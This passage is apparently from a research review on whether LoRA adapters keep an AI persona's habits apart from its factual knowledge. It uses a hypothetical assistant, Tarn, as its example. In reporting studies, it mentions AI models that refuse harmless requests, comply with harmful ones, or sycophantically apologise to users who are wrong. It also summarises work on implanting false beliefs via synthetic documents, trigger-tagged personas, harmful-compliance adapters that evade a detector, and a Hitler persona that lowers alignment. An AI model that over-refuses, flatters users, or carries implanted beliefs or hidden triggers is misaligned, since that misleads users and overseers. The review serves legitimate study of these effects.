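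Old conversations contain many facts that the new model has never seen, such as customers' names, delivery charges and the details of particular jobs. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured how learning new facts affects a model's recall of facts it already knew. They sorted simple questions, such as which country a town is in, by whether Qwen 2.5 1.5B always or never answered them correctly. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other facts that it had known at the start.

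In the first one or two passes through the text, the model mostly learned the question format, and its accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93%. Then it began to absorb the unknown facts, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the researchers trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the new facts caused the damage, not fine-tuning itself. Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights showed the same pattern, losing 11 to 12 points. They lost 18 to 19 points on facts they had known only some of the time, so a test limited to facts the model knows reliably would understate the harm.

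The harm also depends on how closely the new facts resemble old ones. Kaplan and colleagues taught the small model the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Learning a million realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by at most 4. At 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones.

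They explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a subject's representation k to the output direction u of its answer. Learning that new subject j has answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by:

change = η · [u_y · (u_a − ū)] · [k_j · k_h]

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average output direction under the model's current predictions. The last bracket is the overlap between the two subjects. Suppose Tarn's conversations include the statement that 45 of Hollis's own extra-large bricks cover a square metre. If the model represents that brick and an ordinary one similarly, training raises the score of "45" for both. The formula assumes one small step and fixed representations, so it is better at predicting which facts are at risk than how many the model will lose.

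Fine-tuning seems to be especially harmful when every fact of a given type is new to the model. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They first taught a model the facts about 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned all its weights on questions. When every fact of one type, such as the universities, concerned an unfamiliar person, accuracy on that type fell by more than half, and the model's real-world knowledge also declined. Keeping some familiar examples of the same type made the decline much slower.

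Dang and colleagues found that the trained models paid less attention to the name in the question, so they relied on the surrounding words. Errors therefore spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on a task that used similar words to ask something different, but by only 6.7% on one that asked the same thing in different words. This is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' result, since "Bergadena" is spelled like real names. If the new Tarn learns hundreds of unfamiliar answers to "How much is…?", ordinary questions about price and quantity may be the first it gets wrong.

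### How much adapters forget

The adapter's update can change any of the model's answers, including factual ones, even though the original weights stay frozen. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) points out that the standard method has no mechanism to prevent this.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that adapters reduce forgetting. It trained BERT, an older model that classifies text, on several tasks in turn and measured how much accuracy the model lost on earlier tasks. The loss was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with adapters. However, the adapted models also ended with lower average accuracy (59.5% compared with 64.5%), so part of the benefit may come from learning less. The tasks tested classification rather than knowledge of facts.

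When adapters learn just as many new facts as full fine-tuning does, most of the advantage disappears. These are Kaplan and colleagues' results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B:

| Training method | New facts learned | Untrained known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Adapter, rank 16 | about 95% | 81.4% |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
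| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, known facts only | none shown | 95.8% |

The adapters preserved three to five points more than full fine-tuning but still ended about ten points below the 93% peak. The rank-16 adapter did slightly worse than the rank-64 one, so a smaller adapter does not necessarily preserve more.

### Fluent answers with invented content

An adapter can make a model sound more convincing while its facts become less accurate. In *LLiMba*, Ballore (2026) taught Qwen2.5-3B to write Sardinian, a language with about a million speakers. Ballore first trained all the model's weights on 11.5 million tokens of Sardinian text, then compared full fine-tuning with four kinds of adapter on 14,404 instruction examples.

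Before the second stage, the model gave a short, correct answer when asked about Gigi Riva, a footballer who spent his career at Cagliari. After full fine-tuning, its answer was still vague but accurate. With a standard rank-64 adapter, it wrote that people called Riva "the Sardinian Messi" and that he won the 1982 World Cup in Scotland. With a rank-256 adapter using DoRA, which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, it wrote that Riva played seasons at Juventus and Milan and that a Sardinian singing tradition had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Only a rank-256 adapter with stronger scaling produced a full and correct biography.

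The training examples contained the correct facts about Riva, as did Sadasivan's cooking text. Translation scores did not reveal the problems. A rank-128 adapter with stronger scaling scored 25.3 on a 100-point scale of overlap with reference translations from English, compared with 23.6 for the standard rank-64 adapter, but its output described Riva as a goalkeeper for Inter Milan and sometimes switched to Chinese.

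Ballore concludes that adapters need enough capacity, but the comparison does not isolate rank, because the rank-64 adapter also had a learning rate ten times higher than the others and a different scaling rule. Ballore trained each version once and alone reviewed its answers to 11 prompts. The study is still a useful example of how wrong a fluent persona can be, and its model was slightly larger than any of Sadasivan's.

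An earlier study came closer to what Hollis wants, because it tried to copy both a person's manner and the facts behind it. In *Exploring Fact Memorization and Style Imitation in LLMs Using QLoRA*, Vyborov, Osypenko and Sotnyk (2024) trained adapters for a compressed version of Mistral 7B on about a day of interviews with Elon Musk. They concluded that four or five hours of interviews might be enough to copy the style. Their judge, GPT-3.5, showed a modest preference for the style of a model trained once on the full set, choosing it over the original model's in 57% of comparisons.

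To test the models' facts, they wrote 62 questions from three recent interviews and compared the models' answers with reference answers. They report that training helped the models remember facts that Musk repeats often, but their figures give little support for this. The original model's answers contained 49% of the reference facts, and the answers of a model trained on the older interviews contained 50%. The trained model scored better overall because it added fewer facts that weren't in the reference answers, 283 instead of 548. Adding the three recent interviews to the training data made no clear difference, even though they contained the answers.

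About 70% to 75% of the facts in the trained models' answers did not appear in the reference answers. Some of these may have been true, because the reference answers do not list every fact, but the study gives no reason to rely on an adapter for accurate facts about a person's history.

### Reducing the damage

Hollis could mix general material into the training text. Dang and colleagues trained a model only on unfamiliar facts, then added familiar ones. When the familiar facts made up 20% of the examples, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on familiar facts. Even 5% helped substantially, and adding them at the end worked better than shuffling them in. The benefit extended to kinds of fact the added examples did not cover. These experiments used full fine-tuning, so someone would need to repeat them with an adapter.

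Training on familiar material can also reduce accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model only on facts it already answered reliably, its accuracy on facts it seldom answered correctly fell from about 16% to 5%. Hollis should therefore include some general questions that the target answers less reliably, paired with correct answers.

Self-distillation did better in Kaplan and colleagues' tests. It adds a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the same model:

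loss = loss on the training text + λ · KL(earlier predictions ‖ current predictions)

KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The earlier version was a copy saved after one pass through known facts. With this penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts but lost only about 2 points on old ones, compared with 15 without it. The method also worked on ordinary instruction data, where final accuracy on known facts was 85.2% with the penalty and 79.5% without it.

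Learning a disposition changes the model's predictions, so a strong penalty might also hold back Tarn's rechecking. Applying the penalty only to general factual questions, or saving the earlier copy after the model has begun to recheck, could avoid this. These experiments did not include either approach.

It makes more sense to keep memories outside the weights, as saved conversations. In retrieval, a program searches these conversations and puts relevant passages in the prompt, so the new Tarn could read that a customer bought sand. Vyborov and colleagues recommend retrieval for facts that come up only once, but they did not test it. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model was up to 80% accurate on questions similar to the training data but recalled nothing about new entities with uncommon names. This is evidence against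 storing customers' histories in an adapter, but it does not show how accurate Tarn would be with retrieval.

The adapter could still undermine retrieval if it has trained the model to claim memories when the search finds nothing. Hollis could remove most personal details from the training text and add conversations in which Tarn says it has no record of an order. Replacing names with random codes would probably reduce interference with other facts, judging by Kaplan and colleagues' results, but the new Tarn might start addressing customers by code.

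The evidence that a smaller update protects facts is mixed, partly because "smaller" can mean several things. A lower rank did not protect facts better in Kaplan and colleagues' comparison. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) trained a model to recognise digits written out as text, and the model's performance on earlier tasks also appeared to improve with higher rank. Penalising large changes to the weights helped only slightly, leaving 80.9% of known facts correct, compared with 78.0% for ordinary training.

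Training fewer parts of the model is more promising. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention weights, the small model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all the old ones. In the two larger models, they had to train only one attention matrix per layer to get the same protection. Sadasivan's adapter for Gemma changed only attention matrices and still reduced the model's coverage of cooking facts, so restricting training to attention does not guarantee protection.

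It may be simplest to stop training early. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, the model learned the format before it learned the new facts, and most of the damage came later. If rechecking is also easier to learn than last year's delivery charges, Hollis could save the adapter after each training pass, test both rechecking and general knowledge, and keep the last version before general knowledge starts to decline.

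## Whether disposition and knowledge separate in the update

Stopping training early helps only if the habit appears before the damage does. Hollis would have a better option if the finished update had one part for Tarn's habits and another for facts, because Hollis could then keep the rechecking and discard last year's delivery charges. Nobody seems to have tested this on a whole persona, but several related experiments have given mixed results.

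### What the claim predicts

One can write any update as the sum of two others, so the claim has to specify what each part does:

ΔW = ΔW_b + ΔW_f

Let R be a behavioural score, such as the share of sums the model rechecks, and K a factual score, such as the share of questions about building materials it answers correctly. If ΔW_b holds the behaviour and ΔW_f holds the facts, then:

R(W₀ + ΔW_b) ≈ R(W₀ + ΔW) and K(W₀ + ΔW_b) ≈ K(W₀)

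K(W₀ + ΔW_f) ≈ K(W₀ + ΔW) and R(W₀ + ΔW_f) ≈ R(W₀)

Adding only the behavioural part should produce the full change in rechecking and leave the factual score unchanged, while adding only the factual part should produce the full change in the factual score and leave rechecking unchanged. The claim fails for an update if no split meets all four conditions on new tasks and questions. The experimenter must decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a failure, say three percentage points.

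A weaker claim is that a model can use two separately trained adapters at once, one for a habit and one for facts, without either interfering with the other. That would help Hollis if the training text could be sorted into habits and facts beforehand, but not with an adapter already trained on Tarn's conversations, where many replies contain both.

A fair test of whether disposition and knowledge separate needs facts that give the model no good reason to change the behaviour being tested. A model that learns that Hollis's price list is full of mistakes, for example, has good reason to recheck more sums.

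### Why orthogonal updates do not prove it

Researchers often compare two updates by treating each as one long list of numbers and computing their cosine similarity. A cosine of zero means the updates are orthogonal. For example, *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trains separate adapters on three ways of multiplying and uses the cosine between them as a "proxy for separability". However, orthogonal updates do not necessarily do different things.

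Orthogonal updates can still change the same behaviour. Suppose a layer has two units, both with activation 1 whenever a customer sends a sum, and its first output is the rechecking score. The updates [0.6, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0.6; 0, 0] have a cosine of zero, but each adds 0.6 to that score. Orthogonal updates can also interfere with each other. If one makes the model more likely to begin with an apology and the other makes it more likely to begin with a recheck, each tends to weaken the other's effect, because the probabilities of all possible openings add up to one.

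The same thing happens in real adapters. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared adapters that were trained to predict brain activity and differed only in their random seed. The cosine between two of them was 0.026, but the changes they made to the predictions had a correlation of 0.934. Training starts from a random A and barely changes it, and the update BA can respond only to input directions in A's row space. Two random sets of directions are almost orthogonal, so the cosine is close to zero whatever the adapters have learned.

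Adapters with different random A matrices can respond to the same inputs. *LoRAtorio* (2025) points out that an adapter has almost no effect on inputs outside the directions that A reads, but a random A picks up a little of almost every direction. If u is the direction that represents a sum, then A₁u and A₂u are both non-zero, and B₁ and B₂ can learn to turn them into the same output.

Personality adapters show a similar pattern. The model page for persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters* describes four adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on identical data with different seeds. The average cosine between pairs of these adapters was about 0.12, compared with about 0.03 between them and adapters that reduce neuroticism. The page calls the four "genuinely independent solutions", but random starting values alone would produce a low cosine. A cosine of 0.03 between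 a Tarn adapter and a facts adapter would mean little unless Hollis also had the figure for two Tarn adapters.

A high cosine similarity is also hard to interpret. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) studied adapters that a single network had generated from documents describing different skills. The average cosine similarity between the adapters was 0.88, but the small differences between them were enough to identify the right document for all 37 test skills.

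Weights are easier to compare when experimenters control the training closely. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained some adapters to prefer harmful replies and others to prefer unhelpful ones. The main direction of variation in their weights separated the two groups perfectly. But Paul trained all of them with the same seed, so they probably started from the same A matrix. A classifier that recognised these adapters as altered failed on adapters made by another method. It rated every one of them closer to normal than any adapter it had learned to detect.

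*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* recommends comparing activations instead of weights. This avoids the problem of random starting values, but two updates can still have similar effects on the activations at one layer and different effects on the final answer. To test whether disposition and knowledge separate, an experimenter has to run the model and score it on both.

### Adding and subtracting traits

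The strongest support for separately trained parts comes from the researchers who adapted Maiya and colleagues' character training to the Big Five traits. They trained one rank-64 adapter to raise each trait and one to lower it, plus a control adapter with instructions not to change any of them. Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, and they repeated parts of the work on five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. They then combined adapters by simple arithmetic:

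W′ = W₀ + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

Here s₁ and s₂ set the adapters' strengths. Multiplying an adapter by −1 reversed its effect on the trait. For example, reversing a neuroticism-raising adapter made Gemma less frustrated by impossible puzzles, much as the neuroticism-lowering adapter did. When the researchers combined an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion, the score for each of those traits stayed close to its score with that trait's adapter alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

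Each of the ten adapters changed its own trait more than the other traits, usually with little or no loss on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. When the researchers combined five adapters on Llama, the knowledge score usually held up until the total strength reached about twice that of a single adapter. Beyond that, losses became more likely. In larger models, the total strength could be higher before losses became likely. At moderate strength, updates for these traits therefore met the condition that a behavioural update should leave factual scores unchanged.

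These results fall short of showing full separability. The researchers did not train adapters on new facts, so they tested only half of the claim. Their knowledge tests were also multiple-choice and could have missed damage that appears only in longer answers.

Making Llama less agreeable also made it comply with more harmful requests, while making it more agreeable led it to refuse more harmless ones. Even the control adapter made Llama apologise more often when a user wrongly corrected it, by almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did. Apologising to mistaken users would make the model's answers less accurate, although its knowledge might be unchanged.

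The researchers also tried to remove part of an update. They compared the weights of all ten adapters and found a direction that separated them from the unmodified model. Shifting the adapters along this direction removed their traits. The researchers had hoped it would make the traits purer, because the direction looked like a possible by-product of the training method. A direction that looks like a by-product may therefore be necessary for the behaviour.

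Traits also combine when researchers steer activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors for the Big Five that combine by addition and have little similarity to one another. But *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) found a trend toward "broad capability degradation" when it strengthened a neuroticism feature, although scores for creative skill and social warmth rose. The tests measured social ability, not factual knowledge. The results suggest that some traits include doing certain things badly, so a test of factual knowledge should include plain questions as well as scored tasks.

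### One vector for every input

A more precise way to divide an update is by whether its effect depends on the input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained rank-8 adapters on 18 models. If z(x) is the activation that reaches a weight matrix for input x, and μ is its average over many inputs, the adapter's output is:

ΔWz(x) = ΔWμ + ΔW(z(x) − μ)

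The first term is the same vector for every input, while the second depends on the input. A disposition might be stored mostly in the constant term, since Tarn should recheck sums whatever they are about. Facts might need the variable term, since each question has its own answer.

Gröger and colleagues tested each term by removing the other. Their four "traits" were answering in French, using bullet points, talking like a pirate and acting as a grumpy critic. For these, the constant term alone kept 88% of the adapter's effect, and the variable term alone kept 33%. They also tested a letter cipher and a lookup table, two arbitrary mappings that the models could learn only from the training examples. For these mappings, the constant term kept 74% and the variable term 26%. The constant term therefore kept most of the effect in both cases, though somewhat more for traits.

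They then trained the constant part directly, using a shift adapter that adds one learned vector to the activations after each layer, the same for every input. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has 0.04 million trained parameters, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 low-rank adapter. Across 17 tasks, such as answering science questions and classifying news, average accuracy over the 18 models was 62.0% without an adapter, 74.6% with the shift adapter and 74.5% with the low-rank adapter.

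A shift trained on one task lowered accuracy on the other 16 by an average of only 0.4 points, the same loss as a random vector of equal size caused. This seems to support separability, but the shifts were trained on tasks, not personas.

A constant vector can also store new facts, because the model's later layers combine it with the input. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on tables of arbitrary entries. The number of entries the models gave correctly rose to 216 for a table of 300, then fell to 115 for a table of 500. A low-rank adapter stored the 500-entry table equally well at rank 1 and rank 64, with about 95% of entries correct. Its constant term kept only 14% of the effect for tables of that size, compared with 76% for tables of 100 entries. Beyond a couple of hundred facts, the variable term therefore held most of the content.

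Habits and lists of facts differ more clearly in how they generalise. Shift adapters trained on only 32 examples produced 83% of the effect on traits that 80 examples gave, even on new requests. When trained on 8 of the 26 entries in the lookup table, they answered 28% of questions about those entries but 0.1% about the others.

Averaging adapters trained on different examples may be a practical way to remove unwanted facts. Gröger and colleagues trained three shift adapters for each trait, each on a different set of eight examples, and averaged them. The average kept 59% of the full effect, compared with 47% for a single adapter. For the lookup table, where each adapter had learned different entries, averaging reduced the score from 10% to 7%. Nobody has tried this with a persona, but Hollis could train several adapters on conversations with different customers and average them. This might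 strengthen the rechecking and weaken recall of customers' details.

In another experiment, the researchers separated looking something up from the contents of the table. They averaged 24 shift adapters, each trained on a different table, to get a lookup vector. They froze this vector in the model and trained a second vector to store the entries of a new table. The model wrote ordinary text when it had only the second vector, and invented an entry 98% of the time when it had only the lookup vector. When the researchers combined the lookup vector with a different table's entries, the model returned those entries 99% of the time.

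This is the clearest example of an update that holds a procedure and its content in separate parts. The parts can still depend on each other. Here the model could not use the stored entries without the lookup vector, which breaks the condition that the factual part should raise the factual score by itself. The invented entries also suggest a risk for Hollis, because an adapter that keeps Tarn's habit of quoting prices, but not the prices themselves, might make the new model invent prices.

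The separation was also partly built in, because the researchers trained the entries with the lookup vector already in place. An ordinary adapter trained on Tarn's old conversations would learn the habit and the prices together.

### Personality subnetworks

If a model already contains the weights for many personalities, an adapter might only need to select one and could leave facts alone. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for such weights without training. They gave a model text in a given persona, measured how active each input to a weight matrix was on average, and scored every weight:

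importance of wᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| × average activity of input j

For each output, the method kept the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero, which left the subnetwork for that persona. Another version compared two opposite personas and favoured the weights whose inputs differed most between the two.

On a test for power-seeking answers, Llama 3 8B scored 45.5% with a prompt, 60.5% with the best subnetwork and 69.5% with fine-tuning. The subnetworks produced much of the effect of fine-tuning without adding anything to the model, which fits the persona selection account.

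Their work on Llama 2 13B gives less reason to treat personalities as separate components. The sets of weights chosen for opposite Myers–Briggs traits differed in only 0.75% to 1.34% of positions on average. Some personality switches also failed. For INFJ and INFP, which differ in one trait, activations near the top of the network had a cosine similarity of 0.988, and the model tended to slip from one type into the other.

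The persona scores do not measure whether the models kept their factual knowledge. Removing weights that are relatively inactive on persona text could make a model lose facts that the text never mentioned. The results would support separability only if the same subnetworks also passed a test of factual knowledge.

### Facts that bring a persona with them

Other researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on harmless facts about a historical figure could make it adopt that figure's persona on unrelated subjects, which they called weird generalisation. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, who developed Personascope, studied this effect using facts about Adolf Hitler. Each fact was a question with a first-person answer, such as "I was born in Austria near the German border." The answers covered topics like daily habits and favourite music, and none gave his name or expressed a political view.

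They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of these facts. When asked for its name and family history, the model answered as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the text and 99% of the time after five. They then put ordinary AI answers in the prompt, such as a statement that an AI has no physical form. This restored 68% of the lost alignment in the model trained for two passes, but only 14% in the one trained for five.

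They also produced the effect without training, by placing facts in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model five questions about identity and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. With about six facts in the prompt, the model identified as Hitler half the time, and with about 15 it nearly always did. Its alignment score fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53 on the unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a wider set of 38 questions.

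This is strong evidence against one prediction of separability, that learning facts should not change behaviour. The version without training shows that the frozen model already linked the facts to the persona, so an update containing only the biographical facts could still bring on the persona. Dividing the update more carefully would not prevent this, which makes the problem harder to solve.

However, these facts were also claims about the speaker, so a model that learns to say "I was born in Austria" is learning who it is supposed to be as well as where someone was born. A control could state the same facts in the third person. The questions about birthplace and parents also overlap with the biographical facts, so the fall in alignment is better evidence of a change in behaviour than the identity score.

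The researchers also tried prompts with up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds, and found essentially no change of persona. Facts about US presidents and the Terminator did change the models' answers, so the problem seems to come from facts that point to a well-known character. Facts about delivery charges are probably safe, but first-person stories about old building jobs might make the new model behave like a tradesman.

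Models can also learn to adopt a persona mainly in certain contexts. In another version of the prompt experiment, Berczi and colleagues put tags around the Hitler answers and mixed them with untagged answers from an ordinary AI. The model almost always answered as Hitler when the question had the tags, but stayed closer to a normal assistant when it did not. Hollis might be able to tie Tarn's manner to a cue this way without finding separate weights for it, though that manner would then disappear whenever the cue was missing.

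### Facts in feed-forward layers, dispositions in attention

A popular suggestion about where the two parts might be is that facts are in the feed-forward layers and dispositions in attention. Ye and colleagues cite work by Mor Geva and others that describes feed-forward layers as memories made of keys and values. In simplified form, a layer's output for activation h is:

output = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · h) vᵢ

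Each key kᵢ responds to some pattern in the input, and f turns the strength of the match into a weight for the value vᵢ. One key might respond to a question about single-skin brick walls, and its value would make "sixty" more likely. Attention determines which earlier tokens the model draws information from, so it seems a plausible place for habits such as going back to a sum.

Kaplan and colleagues' small model learned almost no new facts through its attention weights alone, which gives some support to the suggestion that learning facts depends on the feed-forward layers. But Sadasivan's attention-only adapter still reduced the facts in Gemma's answers, so leaving the feed-forward layers unchanged may not be enough to protect a model's factual knowledge.

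The suggestion about dispositions has less support. Ye and colleagues found that subnetworks for opposite personalities differed more in the feed-forward layers than in attention. For example, those for introversion and extraversion differed by 1.44% in the feed-forward layers and 1.28% in attention. They concluded that personality depends mainly on the feed-forward layers. The gap is too small to establish that, but if the suggestion were right, the larger difference should have been in attention.

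Paul's adapters changed only the attention query matrices, which help determine what tokens the model attends to, and the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on. Either kind could be used to detect that an adapter had been altered. The query matrices alone were no better than guessing at identifying whether training had reversed the preference for harmlessness or the one for helpfulness. The value matrices did better, but that comparison used only five test adapters, and the interval for the value matrices included chance. The result shows at most that attention can carry information about a disposition, because there were no feed-forward adapters to compare.

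A successful attention-only adapter would not prove that the disposition itself is in attention, because a change made in one part of a model can take effect through computation in another. Gröger and colleagues' shift adapters could add a couple of hundred new entries without changing attention or feed-forward weights. The model presumably used its existing layers to turn the added vector into the right answers.

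### What an adapter can store

An adapter can store a whole document even at rank 16. Swadha and colleagues trained adapters of rank 16, 32 and 64 for Qwen3-8B to recite instruction documents word for word, and all of them succeeded. They then trained a second adapter, a "writer", to make the adapted model write out a document it had stored. On 37 documents not used to train the writer, this recovered 72% to 80% of the key instructions at rank 16 and 92% at rank 64.

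Other adapters were trained on behaviour alone. The model answered requests with a document in its prompt, and an adapter learned to give the same answers without it. These adapters restored 47% to 58% of the document's benefit, but the writer recovered only 1% to 2% of the document's instructions from them. So a model may learn to follow instructions without being able to state them.

It looks as if behaviour and knowledge are separate here, but the writer was trained only on adapters that recite. A writer trained on behavioural adapters recovered about 7%, so better methods may recover more. The task scores also leave out the reciting adapters, so we don't know whether storing a document changed how the model behaved.

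A household text game provides better evidence of the difference. Swadha and colleagues trained adapters on expert games with one arbitrary habit added, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The model with that adapter followed the habit in 87% of games. The unadapted model followed it in only 3% of games when the rule was stated in its prompt. A Tarn adapter might therefore succeed where a written instruction to recheck sums does not.

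Implanted facts can also affect much more than direct answers. In *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues used low-rank adapters to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each fact, they trained on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They called the belief deep if the model used the fact in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represents true statements.

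Many of the beliefs passed these tests. For example, a model trained to believe that people bake cakes at 450°F used that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Most also survived a four-turn debate and an instruction telling the model it had been trained on something false. Beliefs that plainly contradict basic science held up less well. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Testing factual knowledge with only one kind of question could therefore miss a false belief.

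By comparison, methods that edit the components associated with a fact often changed one aspect of it without producing a consistent belief. This is another reason to doubt that a fact is located in a few weights and can be handled separately from everything else.

Training on facts also affected the model's behaviour, even though the facts had no connection with a persona. Without the web pages and a special tag at the start of each invented document, the model was too likely to mention the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. Similarly, Hollis's new model could bring up delivery charges when nobody has asked about them.

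### A two-by-two experiment

A direct test needs four sets of training conversations for each model. Two would show Tarn's habits and two would use a neutral manner. In each pair, one set would teach new facts and the other would contain only facts the model already knows. All four sets should have the same kinds of request and about the same amount of text, and the adapters trained on them should have the same rank.

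The new facts could be invented third-person statements about where manufacturers make their roof tiles. These give the model no reason to recheck a sum and do not describe a character. The experimenter would measure how often the model rechecks its work on new kinds of task, how well it recalls the new facts, and how accurate it is on old facts that are not in any training set.

For each score Y, the interaction term is:

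I = Y(Tarn, new facts) − Y(Tarn, no new facts) − Y(neutral, new facts) + Y(neutral, no new facts)

If the interaction I is zero, adding the new facts has the same effect with Tarn as without. Separability also requires that neither one damages the other on its own, since Tarn could lower factual accuracy by ten points with or without the new facts and the interaction would still be zero. The experimenter therefore has to check how Tarn alone affects accuracy on old facts and how the new facts alone affect rechecking.

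The figures below are invented to show two possible results. All are percentages.

| Training text | Family A: sums rechecked | Family A: old facts correct | Family B: sums rechecked | Family B: old facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no new facts | 20 | 90 | 30 | 88 |
| Tarn, no new facts | 75 | 89 | 70 | 80 |
| Neutral, new facts | 21 | 84 | 31 | 82 |
| Tarn, new facts | 74 | 83 | 52 | 66 |
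| Interaction (points) | −2 | 0 | −19 | −8 |

The results for family A are good evidence that disposition and knowledge separate in the update. Tarn's text increases rechecking by 55 points and lowers the score on old facts by one point, while the new facts barely affect rechecking. The new facts do displace some old ones, but that doesn't count against separability because both are knowledge.

In family B, Tarn's text alone lowers the score on old facts by eight points, so the claim fails even before we consider the interaction. Teaching the new facts at the same time also removes much of the gain in rechecking. If the real results looked like this, separability would depend on the model and would not be a general property of adapters.

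Log-odds are a useful check here because percentages can create or exaggerate an interaction when scores are near 0% or 100%. In log-odds, the interaction for rechecking in family B is −0.81, which is still large. For old facts it is only −0.25, which means the odds of a correct answer are about a fifth lower than the separate effects predict.

The test needs many questions because an interaction combines the sampling errors of four scores. With 500 separate questions for each score and accuracy around 85%, the 95% interval is about ±6 points. Asking all the models the same questions would narrow it. Results also vary between training runs, so five seeds for each combination would be a reasonable minimum, or 40 runs across the two families.

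The experimenter should also add the Tarn-only and facts-only updates together and test the combined update, after checking that the strengths suit each model. If the model with the combined update rechecks sums and answers questions about the new facts correctly, while an adapter trained on both at once does worse, then the disposition and the knowledge can coexist and the problem comes from learning them together. Hollis could then train them separately. Repeating the experiment with attention-only and feed-forward-only adapters would test the suggestion about where the disposition and the knowledge each belong.

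The experiment should also include facts that ought to change the model's behaviour when it learns them, such as first-person biographical facts about a famous person. If its behaviour doesn't change, the behavioural tests are probably too weak to detect a persona, and a result like family A's would mean little.
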